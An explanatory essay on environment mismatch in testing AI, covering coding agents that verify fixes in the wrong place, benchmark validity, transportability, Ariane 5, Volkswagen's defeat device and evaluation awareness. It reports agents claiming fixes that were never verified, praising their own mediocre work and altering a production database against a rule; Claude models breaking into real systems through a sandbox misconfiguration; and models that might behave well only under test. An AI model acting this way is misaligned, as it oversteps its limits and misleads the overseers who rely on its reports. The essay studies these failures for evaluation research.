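# Testing AI in One Environment and Relying on the Result in Another

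## What it means to test a claim in the wrong environment

When people test an AI system or its work, they usually check a claim in one environment and rely on it in another. A programmer tries a repair on a laptop and then counts on it on a public website. A laboratory gives a model exam questions, and a hospital takes the score as a sign of how the model would do with patients. The check can pass without any cheating even though the claim is false where people rely on it. Engineers met this problem long before language models, and two of its best-documented cases involve a rocket and a diesel car. In AI work, it arises when coding agents check their own repairs, evaluators measure what models can do, and safety testers judge how models will behave.

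### A repaired web service

For example, the owner of a small web service for booking appointments might ask a coding agent to fix a confirmation page that shows the wrong hour. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command until it judges the job done. The agent corrects the function that converts times. Then it starts a fresh container, which is an isolated software environment with its own files and settings, loads a test database with a few invented bookings, and calls the function. The function returns the right hour each time, and the agent reports that the bug is fixed.

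Customers still see the wrong hour. The live server may lack the time-zone files that the container had, so the corrected function has nothing to look up. Or it may still be running the old code, because a running program keeps the version it loaded until someone restarts it.

The *claim* here is that customers see the right hour. The *target environment* is the place and conditions in which the claim has to be true, here the live server with its settings, its data and whichever version of the code it has loaded. The *test environment* is where the agent checked the claim, here the container. An *environment mismatch* is a difference between the two that can change whether the claim holds. Whether a difference counts as a mismatch therefore depends on the claim. The container probably also ran on a different machine in another building, but that difference is harmless for this claim. The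 container test is good evidence for a smaller claim, that the function converts times correctly when it has time-zone files, but the agent is wrong to report the larger one. Researchers call the degree to which a result from one setting holds in another its *external validity*, and there are formal conditions for when a result can be applied to a different setting.

The agent also called the function directly instead of opening the confirmation page. Its test was therefore a *proxy check*, which tests a stand-in for the thing the claim is about. It skipped most of the *user path*, the route from a customer's click to the result on the screen. Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) traces many half-finished apps to this gap between users, who describe what they see, and agents, which work from the code.

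Both versions of the example have real counterparts. In *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a live-music app that he builds with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A background job was supposed to mark each concert as live once its start time had passed. The production system lacked time-zone data, so the job, which ran every 60 seconds, could not work out any start time and skipped every show without logging an error. One line in a configuration file supplied the missing data. Meiklejohn also keeps a log of the agent's mistakes. At the time of writing it had 64 entries, 31 of them under the heading of speed over verification, which includes declaring a fix complete without restarting the server.

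Restarting a program is a separate step from repairing it, and some repair systems cannot do it at all. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) describes software that lets a model diagnose and patch failing programs. The paper treats activating a patch in the running program as a separate stage after source repair, and the software has no mechanism for that stage.

A mismatch can be as small as a compiler option. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026), the agent adds a tool for measuring test coverage to the app's server. The tool worked in a special build made for such measurements, but in the ordinary production build the same code crashed at startup and took the site down. The mismatch can also be in dates. *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada, 2026) reports that the project's website calculated phrases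 such as "updated so many days ago" when the site was built and then left them fixed in the pages. Someone checking on the day of the build would have seen correct values, but they became more outdated each day. Yoshimi and colleagues caught the fault by looking at the running application in a browser.

### Who makes the error, and why

A coding agent that checks its own work makes a claim about a program. An evaluator makes a claim about a model's ability to do a certain kind of job. A safety tester makes a claim about a model's conduct, for instance that it will not damage a company's computers when given access to them.

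AI tests usually cover more than the model itself. The model runs inside a *harness*, the software that gives it instructions, tools and a workspace. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and model together. It gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring for comparing models. The model first scored 42%, then 95% after researchers repaired the grading and gave it a less restrictive harness. Those two scores don't show how much of the gain came from the harness. Agents may also be tested in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computer environment in which the model's actions should affect nothing outside. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluation bodies, leaves tests of agents largely outside its best-practice document because sandbox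 configuration and harness design raise questions of their own.

The coding agent stays in the container mostly because a container starts quickly and an agent with free access to the live server can do harm there. Meiklejohn's agent did such harm one evening after he told it that a concert was already under way and the app had not detected it. The agent fetched the address of the production database and changed the concert's status by hand, against a standing rule. That concert was the test case for the repaired code, so the change also destroyed the only chance to see whether the repair worked.

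Convenience also affects the choice of what to test. By March 2026 the agent had written 154 tests of the same app, covering badges, tournaments and song battles, but none submitted a post through the app's own pages, as every user does. Meiklejohn thinks the agent writes tests where they are easiest, for the feature it has just built. Self-assessment adds another bias. Anthropic reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human observer finds it plainly mediocre.

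Automated tests appeal to evaluators because they are inexpensive and repeatable. In a guide to such tests, Anthropic says they are fast and fully reproducible, can run after every code change, and harm no real users if the agent fails. Experts who grade by hand are expensive and slow, and a comparison on live traffic takes days or weeks. Repeatable tests also need a clean start each time. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records left by earlier attempts, so isolating each attempt is sound practice. But a live server has old data, half-finished jobs and other people's settings. Removing these from a test environment makes runs easier to compare, but it also makes the environment less like the place where the agent will work. Anthropic warns in the same guide that automated tests can create "false confidence" when they do not match real usage.

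Safety testers have the least freedom to choose their test environment. Someone who wants to know whether a model would attack a hospital's network cannot give it access to a real one, so they have to use an imitation. Anthropic says that building behavioral tests that give a representative picture of a model in use is an open research problem.

These are good reasons, since few people would want an untested repair to go straight to customers, and a container test catches many bugs. But the result becomes misleading when the report doesn't say that the test was run in a container.

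### Three faults that look similar

A test may be too weak to establish a claim even in the environment where it runs. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a case from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to make an explicit "flush" command work, so that calling it would push waiting text out at once. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote again, and then checked whether any flush had reached the underlying output. A Qwen coding model put a flush inside the *write* function and left the flush command itself ineffective. The patch still passed because the writes had triggered the flush that the test checked for. It failed on the same machine when Gao used a stricter test, which cleared the record of flushes after a write and only then called flush.

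Answers may also have leaked into a model's training data, which specialists call contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as a reason to abandon a benchmark of real software repairs that the industry had used since 2024. OpenAI compares the situation to showing students the questions and solutions before an exam. OpenAI also audited 27.6% of the problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. This grading fault is the opposite of the Django one. New problems would fix the contamination and better tests would fix the grading, without any change to the sandbox.

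An agent may also report success based on a check that never ran. In another of Gao's cases, the model Devstral edited a Django function and introduced a name that the program could not resolve. The test runner needed that function to start, so it crashed before reaching either of the two requested test suites, but the model still claimed a fix. Gao scores such results as unknown, since the tests neither passed nor failed. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives its checking agent the rule that "a check that didn't run proves nothing" and tells it to report the work as unverified, with the reason.

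The booking service example has none of these faults. The agent's test was strict enough for the function it called, the agent had not seen the answers, and it ran what it reported running. Stricter assertions or an honest log would not prevent customers from getting the wrong hour. Only a check on the live server, or in a copy that shares the server's settings and code, would find the problem. The faults overlap in practice, and an agent can easily run a weak test in the wrong place.

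### Changed conditions: Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4, in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. One part of the software aligned the system before lift-off and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that Ariane 4 could restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown. This feature served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

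Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than its predecessor. The program tried to convert a value related to that speed from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion failed and the unit shut itself down. The backup unit, with identical hardware and software, had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

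The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four, leaving three unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but this was wrong for horizontal speed on Ariane 5's flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against the path it would fly.

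The supplier rigorously tested the unit for environmental factors, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. The project also ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with software models in place of the two real units. It had planned to include the real ones but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because the units already counted as qualified and partly because the test electronics could not match their precision. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. A ground test with simulated signals from the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, therefore calls for complete system tests with realistic input data and as much real equipment as technically feasible.

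### A test that the product can recognise: Volkswagen

Unlike Ariane's software, Volkswagen's could distinguish a test from real use. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software in diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the 2.0-litre cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The settlements covered about 590,000 vehicles in the United States.

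Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's notice on how the software detected a test. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which closely tracked the official test procedure. Regulators had fixed that procedure so that every car would face the same conditions. This made the results comparable, but it also let the software recognize the test. Following the procedure more exactly would only have made the test easier to recognize.

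The discrepancy came to light in the target environment. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, analysed emissions from the cars in use and raised questions about the results. Regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second engine setting used only in certification tests.

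A more faithful simulation would have been enough for the rocket, but the cars needed measurements that the software did not recognise as a test. AI models raise the same problem as the cars. It is called *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to detect tests, a model can recognise the signs of a test without anyone having programmed it to.

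A real environment can also be mistaken for a simulated one. In four cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude models broke into real systems.

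## When a result carries over from one environment to another

A test environment always differs from its target environment in some way, and most of the differences are harmless. To decide whether a result carries over, an evaluator has to work out which differences change the result, and by how much. Statisticians have good tools for this, but the tools are much weaker when the system can react to being tested.

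### Splitting up the gap

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, start with a subtraction. They take a model's performance in deployment, meaning real use, and subtract its performance on the benchmark. They then split this gap into one term for each assumption that the benchmark makes and real use breaks:

deployment performance − benchmark performance ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γₙ

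Each Γ (gamma) is the change in performance from dropping one assumption. When all the assumptions hold, every Γ is close to zero and the benchmark score is a good forecast.

One worked example uses data from a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public used language models as medical assistants. The models identified the patient's condition 95% of the time when given complete case descriptions written by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% when the questions were in patients' own words, and to 64% when a back-and-forth conversation replaced the single question. In the trial itself, where people made the final decision, it was 34%. The gap between the first test and the trial is therefore 61 percentage points, made up of losses of 12, 19 and 30 points.

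Raman and colleagues call the assumptions about wording and conversation *task assumptions*. An evaluator can check them by comparing benchmark conversations with real ones. *Outcome assumptions* concern what people do with the model's answers, which no collection of conversations contains. In this example they account for about half the gap, and even a perfect benchmark would not close that half, so Raman and colleagues recommend following benchmark tests with behavioural studies or trials. But the 30 points attributed to outcome assumptions were calculated by subtraction, not measured directly, so they include any other difference between the multi-turn test and the trial.

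The formula is approximate because the size of each term depends on the order in which the evaluator drops the assumptions. Suppose, to invent a number, that switching to conversation while keeping the doctors' wording had lowered accuracy by only 5 points. Changing the wording afterwards would then lower it by 26 points, since the two changes together still bring accuracy down to 64%. Wording would look like the smaller problem in the original order (12 points against 19) but the larger one in the reverse order (26 against 5). The two changes interact in this example because patients' wording lowers accuracy more in a conversation than outside one.

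*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by using the *Shapley value* from game theory, which averages the loss from each change over every possible order of the changes. Here it would assign 19 points to wording and 12 to conversation. These averages add up to the total loss, but they only divide it among the changes and don't predict how much a repair would recover. Fixing only the wording would recover 26 points, not 19. Raman and colleagues use their own terms only to rank assumptions. An assumption that accounts for a large loss in several different orders is worth testing early.

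Zhang and colleagues point out that some changes between environments improve a model's performance. A performance gap near zero therefore doesn't prove that the assumptions hold, because a large loss and an equally large gain may have cancelled out, and the gain could disappear at the next site.

### When the mix of cases changes

The easiest difference to correct for is a change in how often each kind of case comes up. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. On a test with 90% easy cases, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%. If easy and hard cases are equally common in real use, its success rate there is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 40 = 67.5%, even though its success rate on each kind of case is the same as before.

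An evaluator who knows the target's mix can make this correction without running another test. The method, called *reweighting*, multiplies each test case's result by the share of its kind in the target divided by that kind's share in the test. An easy case then counts for 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and a hard case for 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise here because it depends more on a small number of hard cases. In a test of 1,000 cases, the 100 hard ones now get half the weight, and the margin of error grows from about 1.6 points either way to nearly 5.

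Reweighting works only if the success rate within each kind stays the same and the test contained every kind that the target contains. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate these conditions in a model that predicts whether someone has a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. To find out why, they move from one state to the other in three steps:

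1. Keep West Virginia's outcomes but reweight its people towards the kinds that are common in both states. A loss here means that Maryland has more of the people whom the model already found difficult.
2. Keep this shared group but switch to Maryland's outcomes. A loss here means that people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of a job in the two states.
3. Move from the shared group to Maryland's full population. A loss here comes from people who were rare or absent in West Virginia.

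The three losses add up exactly to the drop, although Cai and colleagues admit that the division between the first and third is somewhat arbitrary. Separating the losses is useful because their remedies differ. Reweighting the old data can help with the first loss. The second may require new data from Maryland or extra information about each person, and the third may require a survey of the missing groups.

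Reweighting can't account for a kind of case that the test never contained, because the formula would divide by that kind's share of the test, which is zero. Suppose a fifth of the target's cases are of a new kind and the rest are half easy and half hard. With success rates of 95% on easy cases and 40% on hard ones, the familiar cases contribute 0.4 × 95 + 0.4 × 40 = 54 percentage points. The new kind could contribute anything from 0 to 20, so the evaluator knows only that the overall success rate lies between 54% and 74%. Even a far larger test with the same two kinds would not narrow that range. In the booking example, the test never contained a server without time-zone files.

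Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about *red-team evaluations*, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. If no test prompt produces harm, the testers have learned something about similar prompts. But they cannot put an upper limit on harm in use without an assumption that links the test prompts to real ones, because all of the harm could come from prompts that the test almost never includes. Kaur also found that prompts from the public test sets AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. Those questions represent ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the test sets resemble real attacks.

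Developers of self-driving cars conventionally state such limits as an *operational design domain*, which lists the places, weather, roads and traffic in which the car may operate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats this specification as part of the claim, so extending the claim to a new domain requires new evidence.

### Which differences matter

Reweighting assumes that the success rate for each kind of case is the same in both settings. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) ask what justifies this assumption. They study *transportability*, which they define as a licence to transfer causal effects learned in experiments to a new population that researchers can only observe.

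In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, they can reweight:

effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × that age group's share in New York)

This is the same calculation as the one with easy and hard cases. But suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and the two cities differ in skill. Skill is correlated with age but doesn't itself affect the treatment or the outcome. If the cities differ in skill because New Yorkers are older, the treatment may well work differently there, and the researchers may need to reweight. If the cities have the same ages and New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles result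 applies unchanged, and reweighting would introduce an error. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

Adjusting a test result for request length can easily mislead an AI evaluator who uses length as a stand-in for difficulty. Suppose nobody has labelled the test cases by difficulty, so the evaluator sorts them by length and finds 95% success on short requests and 40% on long ones. In the test, 90% of requests are short, so overall success is 89.5%. In real use half are long, which gives a forecast of 67.5%. That forecast is fair if the requests are longer because customers bring harder problems. But if the company's app pastes standard text into many requests, the problems are the same as before, and success may stay at 89.5%.

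Pearl and Bareinboim also consider a quantity that the treatment itself changes, such as a marker in the blood. The weights must then reflect the marker's distribution in the target population under the treatment, not its ordinary distribution there. Conversations with a chatbot have a similar structure, because what a user types next depends partly on the model's last reply. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that the interface and the user's workflow also influence the next input, and argues that past conversations alone cannot identify the process that produces it. If a company reweights its test to match last year's conversations, it is using a mix that last year's model helped to create, and the new model may lead to a different mix.

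Pearl and Bareinboim draw a *selection diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and an extra marker points at each mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving out a marker is a substantive claim that the mechanism works the same way in both. Formal rules then determine whether the result can carry over and, if it can, which measurements to combine. If every mechanism has a marker, nothing carries over and researchers must start again in the target setting.

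The diagram for the booking service would have markers at the time-zone files and at the version of the code in memory, but not at the building that houses the machine. This defines environment mismatch more precisely, as a difference in a mechanism that the claim depends on. People still have to find the mismatch, because a diagram contains only the differences that someone thought of, and they can misjudge even those, as Ariane's engineers did with horizontal speed.

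Claims about real use often need several transfers in a row. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a common chain. People take a model's high score on a broad test as a sign of general reasoning. They then expect a product built on the model to do professional work, and expect human reviewers to catch its mistakes. Good evidence for each step is not enough, because one step may not establish what the next assumes. For example, one study might test the bare model on legal questions with the relevant text supplied, while another tests memos that a search-assisted product wrote and lawyers reviewed. Both concern legal work, but the first result is not a premise for the second because the studies test different systems on different tasks.

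Reynolds therefore compares neighbouring studies by object tested, population, conditions, outcome and period. For causal claims he defers to transportability, whose formal results are stronger but cover fewer kinds of inference. In his example of a broken chain, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false content) because the tools drew on retrieved documents, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

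### What a pass is worth

Often nobody can measure the gap between the two environments, and the diagram is guesswork. The evaluator still has to decide how confident to be, after a pass, that the claim is true in the target environment. Bayes' rule gives the answer once the evaluator estimates three numbers: how probable the claim seemed before the test, the chance of a pass if the claim is true, and the chance of a pass if it is false.

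Suppose an evaluator is 60% confident in a claim and that true claims pass 95% of the time. Out of 100 such claims, 60 are true and 57 of these pass. If false claims pass 10% of the time, 4 of the other 40 also pass. Then 57 of the 61 passing claims are true, so a pass raises confidence to about 93%. If false claims pass 80% of the time, 32 of them pass, and a pass raises confidence to only about 64% (57 out of 89).

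| Chance that a false claim passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 8% |
| 80% | 64% | 27% |
| 95% | 60% | 60% |

An environment mismatch makes a test less reliable by raising the chance of a false pass. The corrected time function passes in the container whether or not the live server has time-zone files, so if the server lacks them, the chance of a false pass is close to 100%. Running the test again in the container doesn't help, because the second pass has the same cause as the first.

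When false claims pass 80% of the time, a fail lowers confidence by 33 points, while a pass raises it by only 4. A repair that doesn't work in the container is unlikely to work on the server, so a test in an easy environment can be well worth running even if a pass is weak evidence.

Kaur applies the same reasoning to safety tests that find no harm. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of this evidence. It is the chance of the result if the model is risky divided by its chance if the model is acceptable, so a ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. Suppose a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and that a risky model would produce harm on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. Someone who started at even odds should now think there is about a 7% chance that the model is risky. If both rates are ten times lower, the ratio is 0.77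 and the chance falls only to about 43%. Clean results are therefore strong evidence about common harms but weak evidence about rare ones, even when the test environment matches the one where the model will be used.

Larger test sets are one remedy, but Kaur finds that using a test that better separates risky models from acceptable ones takes much less effort. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure to cause harm provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would at the lower rates. The same failure provides no evidence if the campaign succeeds against 90% of both. Laboratories tend to report how often an attack succeeds, but that figure cannot distinguish these campaigns. To estimate the missing rates, testers would need to try the procedure on a model they know is risky and on one they know is acceptable, but few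 publish results even for the risky model.

An evaluator who suspects a mismatch needn't discard the old evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much of it to keep when a self-driving car has driven through a city's winter without failure and will now drive there in summer. In their numerical example, the assessor begins 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in either season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to support a weaker claim, that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The method assumes the least favourable starting beliefs that fit these figures, so its answer is a lower limit.

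After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least 84.4%. Another 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raise this lower bound to about 89.9%, roughly the same increase as 120 more summer scenarios would give. More winter driving adds less and less, because confidence approaches a ceiling that depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, including how sure they are that summer is no worse than winter.

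### When the system can react to the test

The self-driving car's behaviour does not depend on whether an assessor is counting its failures. But an advanced AI model may be able to recognise a test, and if it also has aims that its developers would reject, it has a reason to behave well while being tested.

Suppose a company wants to know before release whether a new model would take an opportunity to do serious harm. The test has to be safe, so the testers limit what the model can affect, perhaps by cutting off its network access or using fake bank accounts. A useful deployment gives the model some real power. Even a very realistic test therefore differs from deployment in at least one way, because the danger is missing. A capable model could detect signs of this difference and behave well only where it can do no harm. AI safety researchers call the change from testing to deployment the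 *safe-to-dangerous shift*.

The test never includes the dangerous situation itself. Evaluators can usually fill such a gap by collecting the missing cases, but here they would have to give an untrusted model a real chance to do harm. The Volkswagen investigators had an easier task, since they could measure the cars' emissions in ordinary driving. Testers also can't easily find out whether a model can distinguish a test from a real chance to do harm. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* points out that measuring this directly requires deploying the model, and deploying it safely requires already knowing that it isn't scheming, meaning hiding bad aims until it can act on them.

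An earlier version of the argument appears in *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It contrasts ordinary science, where researchers can retry without limit, with having to succeed "on the first critical try". Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental one in shaping what AI systems want. Critics of Yudkowsky's framing reply that developers also learn from the many tries that are not critical, and that a model may attempt deception before it is good at it. This is a reasonable hope for early models, but it depends on the clumsy attempts coming first and on somebody noticing them.

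A more direct objection is that the model would have to notice the difference very reliably. A model that misbehaves unless it recognises a test will reveal this on the first test it fails to recognise. If it has a 99% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, its chance of recognising 500 in a row is less than 1%. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* accepts this objection but answers that the model could instead behave well by default and misbehave only when it is confident that a situation is real. It would then pass every test without having to recognise any of them, and it may be able to do harm even if it can recognise only a small share of real situations.

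Under this answer, testers have to make most tests realistic and also consider whether some real situations are too rich or too consequential for any test to imitate. One commenter on the essay doubts that this is the right thing to measure, because a model's behaviour might depend on something else, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. A reassuring measurement of one kind of awareness could then produce false confidence.

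*Bounding eval awareness* proposes a partial solution for models of roughly human-expert ability. People whom the developer trusts take the model's place, explore environments that resemble the tests and others that are dangerous in the way real deployments are, and try to tell the two kinds apart. Developers can also train a classifier on records of these attempts, in case a model would spot patterns that people miss. If neither the people nor the classifier can distinguish the two, a model of similar ability probably can't either. The people's task differs from the model's, which weakens the analogy. But these differences are less worrying than those between tests and real use, because nobody is trying to find and exploit them.

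The proposal acknowledges several gaps. A model may be better than people at inferring hidden facts from small details of a text, and could use that skill to decide where to look next. The experiments would also be costly. And success would rule out only one route to harm, since a model with no consistent aims might behave differently after release without any plan to deceive. A commenter adds that there might be a billion real interactions and far fewer tests, so the testers would have to show that the model could not identify even the most recognisable of the billion as real. That seems to me the hardest problem, because more realistic tests would not remove it.

 

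Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a model has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not in every conceivable situation, and that developers have some control over which inputs those are. This narrows the claim that needs support, as an operational design domain does for a self-driving car. But Carlsmith grants that this provides no extra reassurance about models that fake good behaviour, and that good conduct must still carry over to dangerous inputs on the first try that matters.

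Safety tests also still have some value despite the shift. Suppose the earlier evaluator starts with 60% confidence, and half of all unsafe models would hide their behaviour in any safe test. If a test catches nine in ten of the others, 55% of unsafe models pass overall, and a pass raises the evaluator's confidence to 72%. A test that caught all of the others would raise it to 74%. More tests of the same sort can't raise it above 74%, because every unsafe model that still passes is one that hides.

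That ceiling depends on how many unsafe models would hide, and the safe-to-dangerous argument doesn't include an estimate of that number. It shows that a model could exploit the difference, not that any particular model does. But *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* cites observations of leading models detecting tests and changing their behaviour. Kaur applies this to positive controls. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and the reference model did not, the procedure seems better at detecting unsafe behaviour than it is, and a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than the formula indicates.

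## Coding agents that check the wrong thing

A coding agent can pass a misleading test without having hidden aims. It may run the part of a program that is easiest to run, find that this part works, and report that the whole job is done. Researchers can study this habit because a harness can record every command an agent issues and every result it gets. They can compare this record with an independent test of the finished program to see what the agent checked and whether that check could have exposed any fault that test finds.

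### Following a feature from request to request

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks from 34 code repositories. Each task develops one feature in two to eight stages, the way a user might request it. In a task about the drawing program Excalidraw, for example, the user first wants a menu that creates connected shapes and later wants the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape. After each stage, tests of the program's public commands, interfaces or pages check the new behaviour. They also recheck everything the user asked for earlier and what the program could already do at the start.

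Twelve models attempted every task in the same harness, Claude Code, under three arrangements:

| What the agent receives | Runs that end in full success |
|---|---|
| All requirements at the start | 40.3% |
| Requirements one stage at a time | 51.6% |
| Requirements one stage at a time, with reports of failures | 64.1% |

A separate model wrote the failure reports from the results of failed tests. Each report described one or two problems that a user could see, such as a command that returned the wrong result, without revealing the tests. The agent could then try up to twice to fix the problems before the next request arrived.

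These reports seldom led to a complete repair. Of 733 stages that failed at first and then received a report, only 113 (15.4%) passed all their tests within the two attempts. This measure is demanding because a stage had to meet every requirement so far, while each report covered at most two problems. But agents did little better on single requirements, repairing 91 of 455 (20%), and in 19 of those 91 cases some other requirement still failed. Overall success is much higher because most stages never needed a report and later work fixed some of the stages that still failed after two attempts.

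### What the agents checked in failed runs

With failure reports available, 263 of 732 runs still failed. Feng and colleagues reviewed all of them, using the requests, the reports, the agent's visible actions, its file changes and the final test results. They gave each run a main label for the earliest mistake that could explain the failure, and added labels for checking or repair problems where the record independently supported them. In 198 of the failed runs (75.3%), the agent either skipped a relevant check on the user path or tested a substitute, such as a helper function or a *stub* (placeholder code that returns a prepared answer).

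Two coding agents ran checks that produced real evidence about code that the user's action never reached. In one case, Tencent's model Hy4-Preview tested an internal merge routine, which passed. But the live endpoint, the address where the program accepts requests, still behaved as before, so the problem the user had reported remained. DeepSeek V4 Flash often checked a component that it had registered explicitly, although users would get the default one.

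In a run on the chat program NextChat, Grok 4.6 repaired the first of six stages after a failure report. While revising the second, it introduced an error that stopped the program from reading message content. The error persisted through the remaining four stages, during which the agent added profiles, a status display and themes. At the end, the program met one of its six requirements. Sending one message in the running program would probably have exposed the error.

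In a more successful run, Qwen 3.8 Flash added an endpoint to the server-management program 1Panel. The endpoint relied on a validator, which checks incoming data, but only the server's start-up routine created that validator. The benchmark's test called the endpoint without going through start-up, so the test failed. After one report, the agent moved the validation into the endpoint's own code, and the repair lasted to the end. The first version might have worked for ordinary users, since a server that had started normally would presumably have had the validator. FeatureLoop's tests also run in a test environment, so they can fail code that would work in real use as well as pass code that wouldn't.

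According to the main labels, the program behaved differently from what the user had asked for in 70 runs and would not build or run in 69. In 57, the agent had written suitable code but never connected it to the user path. Poor checks help explain why these faults survived, but in most of these runs the agent had first made an ordinary programming mistake. Even if it had checked the right thing, it would still have had to repair the program, and the 15.4% repair rate suggests that it often could not.

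Feng and colleagues also labelled only failed runs, so nobody knows how often agents used proxy checks in the 469 runs that succeeded. If the share was 75%, as it was among failed runs, then about 36% of runs would have failed with or without proxy checks, and proxy checks would be useless as a warning sign. If the share was 25%, about 63% of runs with proxy checks would have failed, compared with about 16% of runs without them. Even that difference would not prove that proxy checks cause failure, because a program that is hard to run may be harder both to check and to repair.

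The labels have other limits. They come from a single pass through the records, so we don't know how often a second reader would agree. Nine tasks that no model solved account for 108 of the 263 failures, and for these the reviewers had no successful run to compare with. The 75.3% also combines agents that checked nothing relevant with agents that checked a substitute. *FeatureArc* (2026), another benchmark of growing features, uses a finer scale that records the strongest final check in each run, from relevant tests through a manual check or a build to no check. *FeatureArc* also points out that even a relevant test can have the wrong expected answer.

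Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks and included successes in their comparison. Language models read each record and identified when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the environment as it was at that point, ran the official test, and compared the result with the agent's own check.

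Agents checked their work in 99.5% of these runs. They caught 61.4% of wrong solutions and passed about 90% of correct ones. Solutions that passed a self-check were correct only 51.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, these averages imply that a pass raised the chance that a first solution was correct from about one in three to about one in two. The official test ran in a fresh copy of the same environment, so many of the missed errors probably came from weak tests rather than an environment mismatch. The study is therefore better evidence about self-checks in general than about the fault in FeatureLoop.

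### Where the mismatches come from

Most programs depend on services that are awkward to use in a test, such as a database or a payment company's system. Programmers often replace the service with a *mock*, an imitation that returns prepared answers. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test that uses one shows only that the code works with the imitation. The test will still pass even if the real service answers differently or later changes.

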